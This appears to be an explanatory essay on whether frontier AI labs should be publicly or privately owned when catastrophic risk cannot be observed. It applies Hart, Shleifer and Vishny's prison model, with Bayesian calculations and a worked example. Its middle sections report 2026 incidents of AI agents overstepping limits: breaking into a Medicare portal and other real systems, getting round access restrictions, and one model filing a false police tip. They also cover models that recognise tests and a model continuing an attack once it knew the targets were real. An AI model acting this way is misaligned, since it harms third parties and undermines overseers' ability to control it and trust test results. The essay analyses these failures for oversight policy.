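# Public or private ownership of frontier AI labs when catastrophic risk cannot be observed

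## What do economic models of ownership say, and what do they assume?

A frontier AI lab is an organisation that develops the most capable AI models, whoever owns it. The best-known American labs, including OpenAI and Anthropic, are privately owned, and the US government influences them through laws, purchases and pressure. In 2026 several American politicians and commentators proposed that the public own part or all of these companies. Much of the interest is about money and jobs. Another motive is catastrophic risk, the chance of harm on the scale of mass death, national collapse or human extinction.

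Economists have studied for decades when a government should own a risky service and when it should contract with a private firm to run it. Two models matter most for AI labs. The property-rights model concerns who gets to decide when the contract gives no instructions. The soft-budget model concerns funding. If a funder cannot commit to cutting off a failing project (a soft budget constraint), the project's managers have less reason to avoid failure than they would if the funder could (a hard budget constraint).

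Both models were based on ordinary services and firms, where people eventually find out how good the work was. With a frontier lab, people may never find out how close it came to causing a disaster unless one happens. This could suggest that public and private owners would produce the same level of safety, a claim called ownership irrelevance. Whether the claim holds depends on exactly what the models assume about who can observe what.

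### Incomplete contracts and residual control rights

Nobody writes a complete contract, which would list everything that could happen and what each side must do in each case. Hart (2017), in *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, the published version of his Nobel lecture in economics, gives the example of a power plant built next to a coal mine, whose owner signs a contract for many years of coal. The plant needs pure coal, but coal can contain many impurities, and nobody can foresee which one will matter. Ten years later, it turns out to be ash. High-ash coal costs the mine less to dig but costs the plant more to burn, and the contract permits it. The mine's owner can now ask a high price for switching to low-ash coal, because hauling coal from another mine would be very expensive.

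If the plant's owner had bought the mine at the outset, he could have ordered the mine manager to dig low-ash coal and replaced her if she refused. In these models, ownership means the right to decide whatever the contract leaves open, which economists call residual control rights. But buying the mine would also give the manager less reason to come up with ideas, because she would need the owner's permission to try them and he could take a share of the gains in return.

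Hart (2003), in *Incomplete Contracts and Public Ownership*, argues that a government that could write all its goals into a detailed contract with no gaps would not need to own a firm in order to control it. This holds even if the manager knows something the government does not, or can slack off unseen. The government would then need bonuses, reporting rules and penalties to draw out the information and the effort, and these would work imperfectly. But it could offer the same terms to a contractor or to a public employee, so the results would be equally imperfect under private or public ownership.

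Ownership is irrelevant under a complete contract because the contract leaves the owner nothing to decide. When nobody can measure a risk, the parties can write very little about it into a contract, so the owner decides nearly everything that affects it. The complete-contract result therefore doesn't support ownership irrelevance in that case. The claim that public and private owners would still be equally safe needs a different argument, namely that owners who know nothing about the risk have no basis for deciding differently from each other.

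### The prison example

*The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) applies the theory to public services, with prisons as the main case. A government can own a prison and employ a warden, or contract with a company whose owner runs the prison. Either way, the manager can put effort into finding savings, which lower quality as a side effect, and into finding improvements. The two sides cannot describe these ideas in the contract beforehand, and whoever owns the prison has to approve any change in how it runs.

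A private prison operator can cut costs by hiring fewer or less qualified guards without asking the government. He keeps the savings, while prisoners and the public bear the resulting violence and escapes. A public warden needs approval from an official, who can weigh the savings against the danger and refuse. The two managers are in more similar positions when they propose an improvement, such as a better rehabilitation programme, because both need the government's agreement. The private operator must persuade the government to pay extra, and in the model he keeps half the gain. The warden usually gets less than half, because the government can carry out part of his idea with a different warden.

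So the private operator puts too much effort into saving money and slightly too little into improving the prison, while the public warden puts too little into both. Private prisons are always cheaper in the model, and their quality can be higher or lower. The distortion is in how hard the manager looks for savings. Once he has found one, the two sides can renegotiate what to do with it and what to pay. Because both sides see the same facts, they settle on the best use of the idea, whoever owns the prison.

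Whether public or private ownership is better depends on the service. Hart and colleagues favour private firms for collecting garbage, where a bad worker does little damage, and for building weapons, where invention matters and the buyer can write performance requirements into the contract. They favour government for foreign policy, because no contract could describe in advance what the State Department will have to do, and they conclude that maximum-security prisons should stay public as long as limiting the use of force against prisoners is an important aim. A frontier lab needs invention, as weapons-building does, but what the public wants from it is hard to write down, as with foreign policy, so these analogies alone don't settle who should own it.

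"The Proper Scope of Government" offers limited evidence from real prisons, as it acknowledges, but that evidence shows how gaps in contracts arise. An American accreditation body had drawn up 463 standards for adult prisons, which covered even the calories in meals and the time between them. The standards specified how many hours of training guards needed but included little about the quality of the training or the guards. Private prisons were perhaps 10 per cent cheaper per prisoner, mainly because they paid guards less. Over fifteen months, one private prison in Tennessee reported 214 injuries to prisoners and staff, compared with 21 and 51 at two state prisons. The state's evaluators discounted the difference because the prisons may have counted injuries differently.

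The worst case concerned ESMOR, a company that ran a detention centre in Elizabeth, New Jersey, for the federal immigration service. It had won the contract with a low bid that assumed low wages. The contract specified the types of worker ESMOR should hire, but loosely enough that the company could employ people who had previously guarded goods in warehouses. ESMOR broke the contract's terms on training. It also told its guards not to share information with the immigration officials on site. When a riot broke out on 18 June 1995, the guards ran away and called the police from a pay phone.

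Only the warehouse guards fit the model exactly. Skimping on training was a breach, and the government could have done more about it. The instruction to keep quiet doesn't fit either, because it stopped the officials from seeing what they were paying for, and the model assumes they can see it.

The example applies to AI if we treat the public as buying safety from a lab. The public has no general purchase contract with OpenAI, but Hart and colleagues note that any regulation can be treated as an incomplete contract, so the comparison holds. The equivalent of hiring cheaper guards is then something like shortening safety tests before release. The head of a private lab can do this without permission if the rules allow it, while the head of a public lab would need an official to agree. Requiring the official's approval helps only if he can tell how shorter tests affect safety. Otherwise he is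 an uninformed owner, who can refuse a saving but does not know which savings to refuse.

### Unverifiable, hidden and unknown quality

The claim that nobody can see how safe an AI model is can mean any of three things, and economic models of ownership have different implications for each.

Unverifiable quality is quality that both parties can see but cannot prove to a court. For example, a lab might agree with a government to test every new model "thoroughly" and then move half its experienced testers to product work. The lab's managers and the officials who sit in on the tests would know that the tests had got worse, but a judge would have no standard for "thoroughly". The 1997 model covers only this kind of quality. Public ownership helps in such a case because the officials can see the damage and, as owners, can forbid the move without going to court.

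Hidden quality is quality that the developer knows and the owner or buyer does not. For example, a lab's engineers might find in an internal trial that a model sometimes switches off the software that monitors it, and keep the finding to themselves. The problem is then to get the information from the people who have it. An owner might do this better than an outside regulator, by reading internal files or questioning staff, but might not if the staff have reasons to keep quiet whoever employs them.

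"Unmeasurable risk" means unknown quality, or quality that nobody knows, not even the developer. Suppose a model has passed every test and its lab has shown the government all its records. Even the lab's engineers don't know whether the model would still follow its instructions if it were running a country's electricity grid during a war, because no test has reproduced that situation. An inspector with full access to the lab couldn't find out either, because the lab doesn't have the answer.

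A real lab can have all three problems at once. Its managers know how many weeks they spent on testing, and an owner could find out, but neither may know how much an extra week changes the chance of a catastrophe. People who argue about AI oversight often mistake good records of a lab's precautions for a measurement of its danger.

### The assumptions behind the 1997 model

Hart and colleagues state their assumptions explicitly. Some are simplifications with no special bearing on AI, such as having one supplier and one buyer, neither of whom minds risk for its own sake. Four others matter for catastrophic risk.

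- Both sides observe quality. The government and the manager both see what the manager has put into savings and improvements, and what each idea does to quality. They merely cannot prove it to an outsider. Renegotiation depends on this, because two parties can strike a sensible bargain over cheaper guards only if both know what cheaper guards do to a prison.
- Neither side has a wealth limit, so each can pay whatever a bargain requires. The paper drops this assumption when it turns to foreign policy. A private State Department could charge the government for every change of course, and its owner might not be rich enough to pay for that power up front, which the paper counts as a further reason for public ownership. With an AI lab the wealth limit also affects damages, since no company could pay for a catastrophe.
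- A cost cut never does more damage than it saves. Hart and colleagues call this "an important substantive assumption" and concede that failing to train guards could break it. A lab could break it by a far wider margin. If a saving of a million dollars raised the chance of a billion deaths by one in a million, it would cost a thousand lives on average.
- The official who acts for the government represents society. This is the assumption of a benevolent government, one that values outcomes exactly as society does.

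The paper relaxes the last assumption in two ways, with opposite results. A corrupt politician privatises too much, because a company will pay a larger bribe for a prison it will own than a warden will pay for a job he could lose. A politician who wants to reward supporters with public jobs privatises too little. Neither politician wants the service to be more dangerous than the public would like. A government that wanted powerful AI quickly, perhaps for military reasons, would be a harder case than either.

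### Proposals for public stakes in 2026

Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, introduced a bill on 18 June 2026 that would give the public a half stake in each of the largest American AI companies. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from his office, describes a one-time 50 per cent tax that the companies would pay in stock to a public fund. Seven commissioners, nominated by the President and confirmed by the Senate, would use the fund's voting shares to "block decisions that hurt the American people" and to push for better ones. A summary of the bill, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, sets the threshold for the tax at $200 million in annual AI sales. The bill reserves one seat for an expert in AI safety and makes public safety one of five goals, alongside worker welfare, fair competition, environmental sustainability and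 financial solvency.

In the property-rights model, the voting rights are the important part of the bill because they would give the fund residual control rights over the labs. The fund could probably block decisions but not impose them, since other shareholders would keep half the votes. The bill also forbids the commissioners to use the fund's money to bail out AI companies. This is an attempt to impose a hard budget constraint, but the constraint is weak because a later Congress could pay for a rescue with other money.

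President Trump has shown interest in something much smaller. In June he spoke of an arrangement in which "the American public essentially becomes a partner" in AI companies, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). The Miami Herald reported that his administration had already put money into nearly a dozen companies and pledged to take up to 10 per cent of the chipmaker Intel. In July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the government 5 per cent of its shares, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake* (2026).

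A lab that gave away a 5 per cent stake would still count as private in the models, because a stake that size brings income but very little control. It could still affect the government's judgement. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) calculates that 2 per cent of a $3 trillion company is worth $60 billion, and observes that the government would have a financial incentive to help these companies grow. That incentive could make officials worse judges of whether to slow a lab down, without giving them any new power to do so.

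Adam Thierer's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026) rejects both "hard" nationalisation, in which the government owns the companies outright, and "soft" versions such as equity stakes. It appeared ten days before the Sanders bill but after Sanders had suggested the idea. Thierer argues that competition between firms shows which ideas work, and that a government that co-owned AI systems would have to pick the firms and technical solutions itself. He would address worries about AI through broad-based taxes or generally applicable regulations.

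Like Thierer, Hart and colleagues expect public employees to innovate less. They are more careful about competition, pointing out that governments can own several competing firms and that a private firm can be a monopoly. They expect competition among private suppliers to protect quality, provided that customers can judge quality for themselves. Customers can judge whether a chatbot writes good code but not how much it adds to the risk of a catastrophe, and most of the people a catastrophe would hurt are not the ones choosing the supplier. Thierer's argument is therefore strong on innovation but much weaker on safety.

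By early December 2026 none of the proposals appears to have got much further. *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) reported on 1 October that Trump, in an interview with TIME, had ruled out nationalising the labs. Asked why the government did not take shares in them, he answered: "I might. Maybe I could do that." Anthropic and the administration have both denied discussing a stake in that company. Some on the left still call for full nationalisation. *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026), an opinion piece from the end of October, likens AI to a weapon of mass destruction. Roll Call judged in June that the Sanders bill was unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends in early January 2027, and Sanders would then have to reintroduce it.

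## Can the owner of a frontier AI lab find out how safe its models were?

Hart and colleagues assume that both sides can see quality, which is reasonable for a prison. If a company hires worse guards, officials can probably count the extra injuries and escapes within a few years. Officials overseeing a frontier lab would have no catastrophes to count, and even a badly run lab could go decades without causing one.

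### What a quiet record proves

Suppose a government owns a lab and thinks the lab's chance of causing a catastrophe is equally likely to be 1 per cent or 0.1 per cent a year. Over a century, the chance of a catastrophe would be 63 per cent at the higher rate and about 10 per cent at the lower.

A lab of the safer kind has a 99.0 per cent chance of going ten years without a catastrophe (0.999 to the power of 10), and a lab of the riskier kind has a 90.4 per cent chance. If ten years pass without a catastrophe, the chance that the lab is the safer kind is 0.990 ÷ (0.990 + 0.904), or about 52 per cent, under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence. The owner started at 50 per cent, so they have learned almost nothing about which kind of lab they own.

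| Quiet years | Chance that a 0.1% lab gets this far | Chance that a 1% lab gets this far | Belief that the lab is the safer kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 90% | 52% |
| 50 | 95% | 61% | 61% |
| 100 | 90% | 37% | 71% |
| 325 | 72% | 4% | 95% |

An owner who starts out 50 per cent sure that the lab is the safer kind would need about 325 years without a catastrophe to become 95 per cent sure. A catastrophe would be much more informative. The riskier kind of lab is ten times as likely to cause one in any given year, so a single catastrophe would raise the owner's belief that the lab was the riskier kind from 50 to about 91 per cent, but too late to prevent the harm.

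In the 1997 model, the owner has to observe even more than this, because they must see the effect of each cost saving. If the lab's manager proposed shorter safety tests, for example, the change might raise the yearly risk of catastrophe from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent or leave it unchanged. If the owner considered these equally likely at first, they would need about 2,900 years without a catastrophe to be 95 per cent sure that the shorter tests had not raised the risk.

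An owner who has no particular figures in mind can use the rule of three instead. If the yearly risk is p, the chance of n quiet years is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5 per cent when p times n is about 3. So n quiet years rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, any yearly risk above roughly 3/n. Showing that the risk is below 0.1 per cent would take about 3,000 quiet years. The rule is rough for short records, but even by exact calculation, ten quiet years rule out only yearly risks above about 26 per cent.

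Combining the records of several labs helps less than it might seem to. Five labs operating for ten years provide fifty years of experience only if the labs are equally risky and the risk stays the same. Labs replace their leading models several times a year, and the new models can do things the old ones could not, so the risk may change. Extinction would also leave nobody to read the record, so any record people can read will contain no extinction, even if the risk was high.

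### Why more testing doesn't fill the gap

Engineers who write software for aircraft and nuclear reactors met this problem decades ago. In 1993, Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that testing could not solve it. Their example was a system that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. A system that just meets this limit fails on average once in ten billion hours. Testers who ran one copy until it failed would wait more than a million years on average, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

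Even if testers instead extrapolate from how the failure rate falls as they fix bugs, they may find that the program would take too long to reach the standard. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli discuss, a program failed on 98 per cent of inputs after the first fix and on less than 0.1 per cent after the sixth. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the standard, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

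The software reliability specialists Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini came to a similar view in the same year. They showed that if someone knows nothing about a system's reliability beforehand and then sees it run for some period without failing, there is only about an even chance that it will run that long again without failing. By that reasoning, ten years without an AI catastrophe would imply only about an even chance of ten more. They also thought that good working practices and mathematical proofs, though useful, could not close a gap of many orders of magnitude.

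These arguments concern extremely high reliability and don't rule out measurement in every case. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argued that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Butler and Finelli themselves allow an exception. If a system receives only one input a month in real use, testers who can try an input every tenth of a second could test it to the one-in-a-billion standard in about 16 days.

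An AI lab can run huge numbers of copies of a model at once, but this does not qualify it for the exception, because its customers do the same. Suppose they give a model a billion tasks a year, any of which could go catastrophically wrong. To keep the yearly risk at 0.1 per cent, the chance of catastrophe on each task must be no more than one in a trillion. By the rule of three, the lab would need to run three trillion test tasks without a catastrophe to show this, which is 3,000 times as many as its customers set in a year. The test tasks would also have to resemble the real ones, including those set during a war or by someone trying to cause harm.

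Someone must then work out whether each test went well, and Butler and Finelli point out that this often takes longer than running the test. In 2026 it became clear that the labs were far behind in judging their test results.

### When the labs found out what their agents had done

On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself) broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened from documents that the government tabled in parliament. The agent's task was to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from another health agency, it hacked into the Medicare portal and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

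OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, nearly eight weeks after it happened. The team found it while reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It had begun that review because of a separate incident in July, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). OpenAI emailed the Australian agency on 10 September, using an address meant for tip-offs from the public, and staff read the email the next day. The company apologised for both the access and its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

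For the first eight weeks, the breach was unknown even to OpenAI, although its computers held a record of it. It was then hidden for four weeks, because OpenAI knew about it and the Australian government did not. If an owner had asked OpenAI's managers in July how their agents had behaved in June, they would have given a sincere but wrong answer.

The July incident was more serious. During a test of hacking skills, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI asked two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. According to Fortune (2026), they found that Hugging Face overcame the attack only because many of the agents stopped running partway through. The investigators could not establish why, but thought OpenAI had probably ended those tests, perhaps without realising what the agents were doing.

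Anthropic then searched its records of more than 141,000 test runs and announced at the end of July that it had found three cases in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems, the earliest in April (Fortune, 2026). None of the organisations had noticed the intrusion before Anthropic told them (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic later reported a fourth case, and all four occurred in tests built by the same outside company, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts*.

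Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes more cases, involving four kinds of behaviour. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got round restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to escape the limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic judged that the real-world impact was minimal.

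One of the forms was for sending tips to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic had set a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. It had told the model not to log in, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but "the instructions did not rule out form submissions", according to the report quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). On 18 July the model reached a page about an unsolved murder and filled in the tip form, writing that it recalled someone near the scene who matched the description, although the page contained no description.

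Anthropic found the tip in its own test logs on 28 September, more than ten weeks later, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reported that Anthropic told the police on 7 October. The police, who had not known about the tip, then found it in the website's records, marked as spam. They called the delay "unacceptable". Anthropic has turned off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it is confident that its monitoring can catch such behaviour.

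An owner can evidently learn about particular acts if the lab keeps logs and someone searches them, and outside assessors can do some of the searching. But this knowledge came weeks or months after the event, when an owner could still dismiss a manager but could no longer bargain over the decision that caused the trouble. The logs also do not contain the figure an owner most needs, the probability that a similar act will one day kill a great many people. A public owner would have inherited the same unread logs and might have paid for more people to read them, but those readers would not have found that probability either.

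### Models that recognise tests

Labs test models before release so that they don't have to learn from accidents. A test is informative to the extent that a model behaves in it as it would in real use. Some models can sometimes tell when they are being tested, according to 2026 system cards, which labs publish with new models, and 2026 reports by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, a good result is weaker evidence that the model is safe.

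Passing a safety test is weaker evidence of safety if a dangerous model can recognise the test and behave well. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a safe model passes a test 99 per cent of the time and a dangerous one 20 per cent of the time. An owner who initially thinks the two equally likely can be 83 per cent confident that a model is safe after it passes. If the dangerous model recognises nine tests in ten and always behaves well in those, it passes 92 per cent of the time. A pass then leaves the owner only 52 per cent confident, about as confident as ten years without a catastrophe would. Repeating the test adds little if the model recognises every version of it.

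A test can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. In the incidents Anthropic found in the summer, the company had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet. A model that treats its targets as imaginary may attack them more freely than it would attack real ones. One internal research model stopped on its own once it concluded that the system it had broken into was real.

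Another model, Claude Mythos 5, did not stop. In its September assessment of these incidents, Anthropic edited the record of one case to make it clearer that the targets were real, then ran the model from there. The model acknowledged that real harm was more likely and continued the attack. Anthropic also reported that the models never tried to hide what they had done and kept to the exercises they had been given. It thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody asks for a cyberattack. Because the two models responded so differently to the same discovery, an owner could not apply one general correction to test scores.

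Even a test that no model recognises covers only the behaviour its designers thought of. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Haiku 4.5 included assessments of the model's safety when working autonomously. heise online's *Anthropic finds answer* reports Anthropic's later statement that every Claude model from Haiku 4.5 onwards gets full marks on its test for agentic misalignment, which checks whether a model will resort to acts such as blackmail. Haiku 4.5 was also the model that wrote to the Philadelphia police. The test may measure blackmail accurately, but filing false witness statements was a different problem, and the instructions for the web-page task did not cover it.

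### How far expert estimates diverge

When records and tests cannot yield a probability, people turn to expert judgement. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making models pursue the aims their developers intend (alignment science), said in 2026 that he puts the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that he considers the risk from current models low. He worries about superintelligence, which he thinks could come from AI systems that help to build ever more capable successors.

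Other researchers disagree widely among themselves about the risk. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, the largest such survey up to then. Between 38 and 51 per cent of them, depending on how the question was worded, gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. The survey set no ten-year limit, so its answers aren't directly comparable with Hubinger's. The British politician Darren Jones, who called for an international treaty on superintelligence, wrote that the debate ran from fears about "the end of humanity" to claims of "marketing hype".

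A lab's official assessment may contain no number. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic described the risk from actions that its models take largely on their own as low but not negligible, according to Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026). People could agree with that description and still disagree about the probability by a factor of a thousand, as NASA's engineers and managers did about the Space Shuttle.

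Experience will be slow to settle the matter. A 10 per cent chance of catastrophe over ten years, spread evenly, is about 1 per cent a year, the same as for the riskier lab in the earlier example. If no catastrophe had happened by 2036, someone who believed the risk was 0.1 per cent a year could cite that as evidence, but Hubinger could reply that he had also put the chance of such a decade at almost 90 per cent. If most of the danger comes late in the decade, with more capable systems, the quiet years before then are even weaker evidence of low risk.

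An owner deciding whether to allow shorter safety tests therefore cannot look up the answer. He can choose an expert to believe, but he cannot base that choice on anyone's record of forecasting extinction.

### What near misses can add

Labs can, however, measure small failures and make them rarer. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of results that Anthropic published, reports that in one set of tests the failure rate fell from 25 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.8 per cent for the later Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's monitoring found that the newer model got round restrictions in fewer than one in 10,000 of its responses. That could still mean up to 100,000 cases in every billion responses, but an owner could require the lab to reduce the measured rate. Anthropic's alignment researchers argue that concrete failures, such as an agent altering records or hiding a code change, let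 developers measure similar ones and build safeguards against them.

Near misses are also much more common than disasters, so an owner can learn from them far more quickly. Suppose the riskier kind of lab averages ten near misses a year and the safer kind averages one, that near misses are independent, and that one in a thousand becomes a catastrophe at either lab. The yearly risks of catastrophe are then about 1 per cent and 0.1 per cent, as before. A year with exactly one near miss is about 800 times as likely at the safer kind of lab as at the riskier kind, whereas ten years without a catastrophe are less than 1.1 times as likely.

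All of this depends on the one-in-a-thousand figure, which nobody can measure without catastrophes to count. If the riskier lab trained its models until near misses fell from ten a year to one, but the training removed only the harmless kinds, each remaining near miss would be ten times as likely to end in catastrophe. The lab's risk would still be 1 per cent, but its owner would believe it had fallen to 0.1 per cent.

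Small failures are a good guide to the chance of a disaster when the disaster would consist of the same steps and engineers can observe how often each step happens. Suppose a catastrophe required an agent to escape its test environment (one time in 100), the monitoring to miss it (one in 10) and the staff to fail to stop it in time (one in 10). The chance of all three would be one in 10,000 if the steps were independent. But an agent clever enough to escape may also be clever enough to evade the monitoring, and staff who have seen no warning will not intervene. In the worst case, every escape would lead to a catastrophe, and the chance would be one in 100. Butler and Finelli made the same objection to aircraft designers who relied on separately written programs as backups for each other. The designers assumed that the programs would fail independently, but no feasible experiment could show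 this at the level of reliability required.

Some of the 2026 incidents seem to share a cause with more dangerous failures that could happen later. Anthropic attributes most of the behaviour in its October report to what it calls "persistence", in which Claude cannot finish a task and works around a restriction instead of stopping. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying it is changing its training to reduce this. If a future catastrophe came from a persistent agent with greater skills and access to more important systems, less persistence today would be good evidence of progress, as long as the improvement carried over to the more capable models.

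The evidence is much weaker for dangers that appear only above some level of ability. The superintelligence that Hubinger fears is one such danger, and a model that cannot design a better successor will produce no near misses of that kind. The evidence is weaker still for a model that behaves well until it is in a position to succeed at something harmful, because its count of small failures would fall just as a safe model's would.

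Even where near misses are informative, the number a lab reports depends on how hard it searches for them. Anthropic had found three cases of models breaking into real systems after reviewing 141,000 runs, and had scanned 481 million transcripts by the time it reported four. A lab that never searched would have reported none. An official who used reported incidents to compare a public lab with a private one could reward whichever had searched less.

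## What happens to the property-rights model when nobody can see safety?

The 1997 model assumes that owner and manager can both see how cost savings affect safety, but the owner of a frontier lab cannot see this for most savings. The model is simple enough to solve again without that assumption. The new solution shows which differences between public and private owners depend on being able to see safety.

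### The model in symbols

In the model of Hart and colleagues, the manager of a facility chooses two amounts of effort, both measured in dollars. He puts e into cutting costs and i into improving quality. The service is then worth B to society and costs him C to provide:

B = B0 − b(e) + β(i)

C = C0 − c(e)

B0 is the value of the basic service that the contract describes, and C0 is its cost. Cost-cutting saves c(e) but does damage worth b(e). Improvements add β(i), net of the cost of introducing them. At an AI lab, c(e) could be the saving from cheaper safety tests, b(e) the expected harm from the extra risk, and β(i) the value of a better way to detect dangerous behaviour.

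A prime mark stands for the effect of one more dollar of effort, so c′(e) is the extra saving which that dollar brings. Savings and improvements get harder to find as the manager goes on looking, so c′ and β′ fall as effort rises. Society does best if he stops when one more dollar of effort brings exactly one more dollar of net benefit:

c′(e) − b′(e) = 1 and β′(i) = 1

Once the manager has come up with his ideas, he and the government bargain over them. Each side gets what it would have had without a deal, plus half of whatever the deal adds. Ownership matters because it determines what happens without a deal.

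A private manager needs no deal to make a saving, so he keeps all of it, but he gets only half the value of an improvement. He therefore maximises c(e) + ½β(i) − e − i, which leads to the private conditions:

c′(e) = 1 and ½β′(i) = 1

The damage b appears in neither condition, because somebody else bears it.

A public manager needs a deal for both. Without one, the government would lose only the share of his ideas' value that depends on him personally, which the model calls λ. It runs from 0, for a manager whom anyone could replace, to 1, for a manager without whom the ideas are worthless. The two sides bargain over this share and he gets half of it, so he maximises (λ/2)[c(e) − b(e) + β(i)] − e − i. The public conditions are:

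(λ/2)(c′(e) − b′(e)) = 1 and (λ/2)β′(i) = 1

This time the damage counts, because an official who can see it deducts it from what the saving is worth to the government.

Comparing these conditions gives the pattern from the prison example, in which the private operator cuts costs too much and the warden puts too little effort into both cutting costs and making improvements. The warden works as hard on improvements as the operator only if λ is 1. Under the other main propositions, private ownership is better when savings do little damage. It is also better when there is little to save and the public manager is easy to replace, because the private manager's stronger incentive to make improvements then determines which owner is better. Public ownership is better when the damage nearly cancels the savings and either improvements are unimportant or λ is close to 1.

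In the model, the private manager owns the facility he runs, but few heads of AI labs own the whole company. Hart and colleagues expect the excessive cost-cutting to persist even when managers don't own the whole company, since shareholders and managers can split the savings and ignore the effects on everyone else.

### Solving the model without visible safety

Suppose the government and the manager can both still see how much money an idea saves, but neither can see b or β. Hart and colleagues do not solve this case. The solution below keeps the rest of their model and starts with an official who ignores any damage he cannot see.

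When nobody can see a safety improvement, a private lab cannot charge the government more for it, and a public lab's manager cannot use it to bargain for better pay. The manager's reward for i therefore falls to zero under either owner, and so does his effort on i. This removes the main advantage of private ownership in the original model, its stronger incentive to improve quality.

The private condition for savings is still c′(e) = 1, because the private manager was already ignoring the damage when everyone could see it. The public condition changes. An official who ignores the damage treats a saving as worth its full value in money, so the condition becomes:

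(λ/2)c′(e) = 1

Public and private ownership still lead to different results when nobody can see safety. A private manager keeps every dollar he saves, while a public manager keeps at most half, because he must share the saving with a government official to get approval. The public manager therefore searches less hard for savings and does less damage to safety. The official can't judge safety, so his right to refuse matters only because it reduces the manager's reward for finding savings.

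When nobody can see quality, private ownership can no longer lead to higher quality than public ownership, because neither manager makes improvements and the private manager cuts costs more. Hart and colleagues discuss a simpler model without improvements, which gives the same choice between lower costs and higher quality. They prefer the model with improvements because private contractors often deliver both. That is a good reason when buyers notice improvements, but it does not apply to safety that nobody can see.

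A lab's customers notice some improvements, such as better programming, and will pay for them, but these improvements may carry unseen risks. For example, a model that persists with difficult tasks is more useful, but Anthropic blamed persistence for most of the rule-breaking it reported in October 2026. Such an improvement works like a cost saving in the property-rights model because it brings a visible reward while causing damage that nobody can observe. A private lab has a stronger reason than a public one to pursue it, especially since it can sell to many customers and doesn't have to bargain with one government.

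The result that i falls to zero assumes that pay is the only motive. Some researchers work on safety because they care about it, and would do so for either owner.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented because Hart and colleagues give none. Suppose effort e saves c(e) = 20√e, with both measured in millions of dollars, so $1 million of effort saves $20 million and $100 million saves $200 million. Suppose also that each dollar saved does 90 cents of damage, so b = 0.9c, and that the public manager is irreplaceable, so λ = 1.

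The example relaxes Hart and colleagues' assumption that damage rises at a constant or increasing rate with the manager's effort (convexity). Here, damage rises at a decreasing rate, in step with the savings. The conditions still identify a single best choice because the net gain of 2√e also rises at a decreasing rate.

| Who decides | Condition | Effort | Saving | Damage | Saving minus damage minus effort |
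|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for society | c′ − b′ = 1 | 1 | 20 | 18 | 1 |
| Private owner | c′ = 1 | 100 | 200 | 180 | −80 |
| Informed public owner | ½(c′ − b′) = 1 | 0.25 | 10 | 9 | 0.75 |
| Uninformed public owner | ½c′ = 1 | 25 | 100 | 90 | −15 |

The private manager spends 100 to save 200 and gains 100, while the public suffers damage of 180. The uninformed public owner saves 100 and gives half to the manager. The official thinks the government has gained 50, but it has lost 40 because there is 90 in damage he cannot see. The manager gains 25 after subtracting 25 for his effort, so society is 15 worse off.

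Public ownership scores far worse when nobody can see safety than when safety is visible, and worse than leaving costs alone, which would score zero. It is still much better than private ownership, though its advantage in this example falls from 80.75 to 65.

Even the private owner's savings are worth 20 more than the damage they do. Society loses because the manager spends 100 to obtain that net gain of 20. Losses could be much greater if a saving did more damage than it was worth, but the model excludes that case.

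The ranking also depends on how much damage each dollar saved causes. The next table varies only that damage.

| True damage per dollar saved | Best possible | Private owner | Informed public owner | Uninformed public owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 75 | 75 |
| 25 cents | 56 | 50 | 42 | 50 |
| 50 cents | 25 | 0 | 19 | 25 |
| 90 cents | 1 | −80 | 0.75 | −15 |

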